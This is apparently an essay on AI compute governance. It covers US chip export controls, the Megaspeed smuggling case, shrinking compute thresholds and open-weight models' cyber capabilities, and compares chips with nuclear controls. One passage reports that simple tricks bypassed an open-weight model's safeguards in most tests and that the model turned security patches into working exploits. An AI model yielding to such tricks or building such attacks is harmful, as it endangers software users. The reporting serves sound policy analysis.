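The new rule came during a chip-smuggling scandal. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Commerce of acting too late, although Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed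 in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to protect relations with China. According to the BIS press release on the rented-chips rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days, and he told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $30,000 each, that would be about 330,000 chips, but both numbers are rough. At a hearing on 3 December, senators were still pressing Huang on how many chips had reached China and how (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

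Congress is close to restricting the administration's discretion. On the same day, the last lawmaker needed to approve the move agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Other proposals before the Senate would have Commerce track exported chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

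### Have the controls worked?

The export controls have kept China short of compute. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. It averaged two forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips and the other of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a newer model. IAPS cites a range of about 227,000 to 606,000 Hopper-equivalents a year. Even the top of that range is well below the number of H200s that Washington was prepared to let China buy. Chinese AI companies say the chip shortage is their critical bottleneck.

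Some of China's supply has also depended on foreign factories. In late 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used the company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC for one of its processors. So the controls were being evaded, but Huawei would hardly have gone to that trouble if Chinese factories could have met its needs.

But the shortage has not left Chinese models far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same score on an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

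When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, its lag was 64 days, down from 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, two earlier Chinese models. If the controls were becoming more effective every year, as Heim expected, these lags should have grown. Three releases are not many, and an American lab may have a better model that it hasn't released, so the true gap could be larger. Still, Raschka's figures are evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips must leave a country ever further behind in the quality of its best model.

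Heim answered this before the latest figures came out, in a RAND commentary of May 2025. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and argued that the lasting US advantage was in the total amount of compute. One large cluster is enough to train a good model, but widespread use and research take many more chips. His argument is plausible and fits the production figures. It also changes the purpose of the controls. They may limit how widely China can use advanced AI, but they would have delayed China in getting a dangerous capability by only a few months.

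Critics argue that the controls have helped China's chip industry by protecting its market and giving it a reason to develop faster. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached this conclusion. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) thinks controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He wants the United States to combine narrower restrictions with sustained investment in its own industry.

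Beijing's treatment of the H200 complicates the critics' case. When Washington offered better chips than China could make, Beijing kept most of them out to reduce its dependence on American technology. So selling chips does not reliably keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, and China would probably be building its own industry even without the current controls. The earlier controls may well have convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, but relaxing them now doesn't reverse that. CNAS thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is currently the main limit on Chinese production, and that output could rise significantly if China solved it.

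Jensen Huang objects that the restrictions hurt American business. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). So far Nvidia's accounts show little sign of harm. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and licensed Hopper sales to China were only about 2 percent of that. Nvidia would surely sell more in China without the restrictions. But TSMC's chief executive has described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, so Nvidia can find other buyers for most of the chips it can't sell to China. Huang's objection will become stronger if supply catches up with demand, because lost Chinese orders would then leave factories idle, and Huawei could use its income from Chinese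 customers to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

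## How long the approach can work and what it could cost

Chip registers, compute thresholds and export controls all depend on dangerous models needing a lot of compute. In June 2023 Wiblin told Heim that, on current trends, people would be able to train really dangerous models on their home computers in about ten years, and that controls on large data centres would then no longer be enough.

Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more FLOP. Algorithms also get more efficient, so a model of a given ability needs fewer FLOP. Wiblin asked when someone could train GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of the roughly $100 million it had cost. Heim assumed that the compute needed halves every year and that chips' performance per dollar doubles every two years. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so a thousandfold cut takes nearly seven years, though Heim said seven to eight.

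Heim doubted costs would fall so fast. His figure for algorithmic progress came from image recognition, leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, and chips' memory was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that when costs fall exponentially, such obstacles add only a year or two. Many organisations can also spend far more than $100,000.

### The shrinking compute requirement

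Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that the requirement falls threefold every year. After three years it would be 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 H100s would need 19 months to train the original model, but only three weeks to train its equivalent three years later. The second run would fall below even the EU's threshold. A developer with 500 chips could finish it in seven months without appearing in the register Heim wanted.

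Threefold is a common estimate, but newer ones are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and fitted the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The average estimate of k was 0.168, based on families of models that one company had trained in the same way. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The estimate of k is uncertain enough that the yearly improvement could be anything from none to fiftyfold.

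Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold for developers catching up to a capability someone else has already reached. After three years at tenfold a year, 100 H100s could train the model in the example within a month. With chips' performance per dollar now also growing by 49 percent a year, Heim's thousandfold fall in cost would take about two and a half years.

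However, small developers may not get the whole benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper's experiments were tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the pattern extends to frontier models.

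Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including the outputs of stronger models. In one early case of distillation, the small model kept 97 percent of the large one's ability for 3 percent of the training compute, but distillation requires someone to train the large model first.

These estimates are too rough to predict when a register will stop working. But even at twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a threshold that catches a given capability today will miss it within a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must therefore cover a lot of compute from the start or keep expanding.

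### Heim's reply

Heim accepted most of this. He told Wiblin that controlling compute "buys us a couple of more years", and that the largest developers would stay ahead and could use their lead to prepare defences. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out the reasoning.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the largest developers too. A large developer therefore reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company follows, and an individual can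 eventually afford it, but by then the large developer has a better model.

Leading developers also keep spending more on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, a leading developer's training runs improve each year as if its compute had grown fifteenfold, while a developer with a fixed number of chips gets only the threefold improvement from efficiency.

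A government that watches a few large developers should learn of a dangerous capability before it spreads. The developers could then use their best models to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why this might fail. If models stop improving at some task, other developers catch up. In some fields attack is easier than defence, and even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. A leading developer can also end its head start by publishing its model's parameters.

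### The test in 2026

A case in cybersecurity has now tested this reply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, and by late May it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

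The head start lasted about five months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could also build complete attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI measured a similar delay. Its report, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

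The gap also seems to have narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in July that two earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Other results are more reassuring. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. It scored 32.2 percent overall, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *How far behind are open models?* finds a general lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

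Heim was right that the leaders would stay ahead and that their lead would be useful for defence. But they are only months ahead of open-weight models, and flaws are slow to repair. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. A repair can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

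A large company trained GLM-5.3 and then released its parameters, which differs somewhat from the future Wiblin feared, in which people train such models on home computers. A lower compute threshold would therefore not have helped, but a rule about releasing parameters might have. Running a model is also much easier than training one, and a register of data centres cannot track models that run on home computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

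### Surveillance, power and outdated rules

A government could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller amounts of compute, but then it would be watching more people who have done nothing wrong. Heim agreed with Wiblin that some of these mechanisms could enable "a surveillance state". His main reassurance was again that the mechanisms concern only data-centre AI chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these were about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022.

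That reassurance gets weaker as thresholds fall towards the computing power that universities and small companies have. Even a fixed threshold covers more people over time. At the current rate of improvement, computing that costs $100 million today would cost less than $2 million in ten years, and identity checks meant for a few very large companies would cover ordinary businesses. A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep catching the same capability, but raise it to keep exempting ordinary companies, so it must eventually choose between missing some dangerous models and monitoring a large part of the economy.

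Control over compute is also power over the people who depend on it. Amazon stopped hosting the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite this as a provider restricting a harmful service, but it also shows how much one company can decide. Sastry and colleagues warn that with more central authority, large companies could try to turn the rules against competitors, and governments could suppress dissent. Records of who owns which chips would attract spies. Heim suggested that data centres might need "a big red off switch" in case a model got out of control, but an attacker who gained access to a remote switch could use it too.

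Heim's defence plan makes this harder to avoid, because it works only if a few companies and governments keep the best models. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and stop attacks faster than any human could follow. He found it hard to see an alternative, but said the idea set off his "authoritarian alarms".

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards:

1. Leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips alone.
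2. Protect privacy, for example by checking only direct buyers of large amounts of compute and relying on records such as chip-hours.
3. Restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
5. Write limits on the regulator's powers into law, with public reports, protection for whistleblowers and appeals to the courts.

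The annual review addresses a real problem, since the diffusion rule remained in the regulations long after the US government stopped enforcing it. But Sastry and colleagues admit that exempting small-scale computing means many risky capabilities will become achievable with compute that nobody governs. They expect society to use the time before that happens to build defences.

They also cite two critics of centralised control, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Anyone who thinks such control is dangerous in itself has good reason to find these safeguards insufficient, because a later government that doesn't respect courts and public reports would inherit the register and the off switch. The safeguards are more convincing for a narrow reporting duty, which leaves little to abuse, than for a system that decides who may use computing power.

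### Chips and uranium

Governments have controlled nuclear technology through its physical inputs for decades. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and data centres to enrichment plants. Both kinds of facility are expensive and difficult to build, and what they produce can be useful or dangerous.

Border guards can detect uranium with instruments because it is radioactive, whereas a smuggled AI chip looks like any other electronics. But the supply of chips is easier to control, because some steps in their production depend on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

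Enriched uranium also has few uses, so an inspector who finds weapons-grade material has a fair idea what it is for. A data centre can train a medical model one month and a hacking model the next, and a single general-purpose model may be good at both medicine and hacking. Chip controls therefore put far more legitimate activity at risk than nuclear controls do.

An equally important difference is that the requirements for a dangerous AI model change much faster than those for a nuclear bomb. The amount of enriched uranium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes from year to year, so inspectors can work with a fairly stable "breakout time", the minimum time a country needs to make enough for one weapon. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls several-fold every year, so the same data centre gets closer to being able to produce one even if it adds no chips.

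Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can identify uranium by its radiation, but chips have no comparable signature, and examining what they compute could expose trade secrets. Inspecting warheads poses a similar problem, so engineers developed "information barriers" that confirm a warhead complies with an agreement while revealing little else. Sastry and colleagues hope that privacy technology can do the same for AI.

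The comparison with nuclear controls is weakest once a dangerous model exists. A terrorist with a stolen bomb design still needs uranium, but anyone with a model's stolen or published parameters has the model itself. Nuclear controls have a good record, with no case of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, although North Korea built its arsenal partly through smuggling. Countries developed those controls over decades, mostly in response to crises, while defenders had about half a year to respond to the 2026 cyber models.

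Heim borrowed the idea of a "compute bank" from nuclear policy. A nuclear fuel bank stores reactor fuel for countries that can't buy it elsewhere, so they have less reason to build enrichment plants. A clear advantage of a compute bank is that, unlike fuel, the chips would stay in the international agency's data centres.

The agency would also have enormous power. A fuel bank backs up an ordinary market, but a compute bank strong enough to control frontier AI would have to replace much of the market. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and belongs to a private American company. Neither its owner nor the US government seems likely to hand it over without a crisis. Heim told Wiblin, "I'm not saying that a compute bank is a good idea."

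### Could regulation stunt AI?

Regulation could also delay the benefits of AI. Some supporters of nuclear power say that heavy regulation made reactors so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more coal and gas instead, though others put more blame on poor project management or public fear after accidents. The public blames a regulator for an accident it allowed, but rarely notices when a medicine arrives late because the regulator delayed a model.

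So far compute rules have not had this effect on the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. But the laws now in force mostly require developers to report and manage risks, whereas a reactor operator needs permission before starting. A licence for large training runs, which Heim also considered, would be closer to the nuclear model and carry more of its risk. Few companies would need a licence, but a delay would also affect the thousands of others that build products on frontier models.

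The safeguard about irreparable harm could limit this. Under it, a government could require a licence for a training run that might produce a model capable of helping with biological weapons, but it should leave a chatbot's bad financial advice to the courts.
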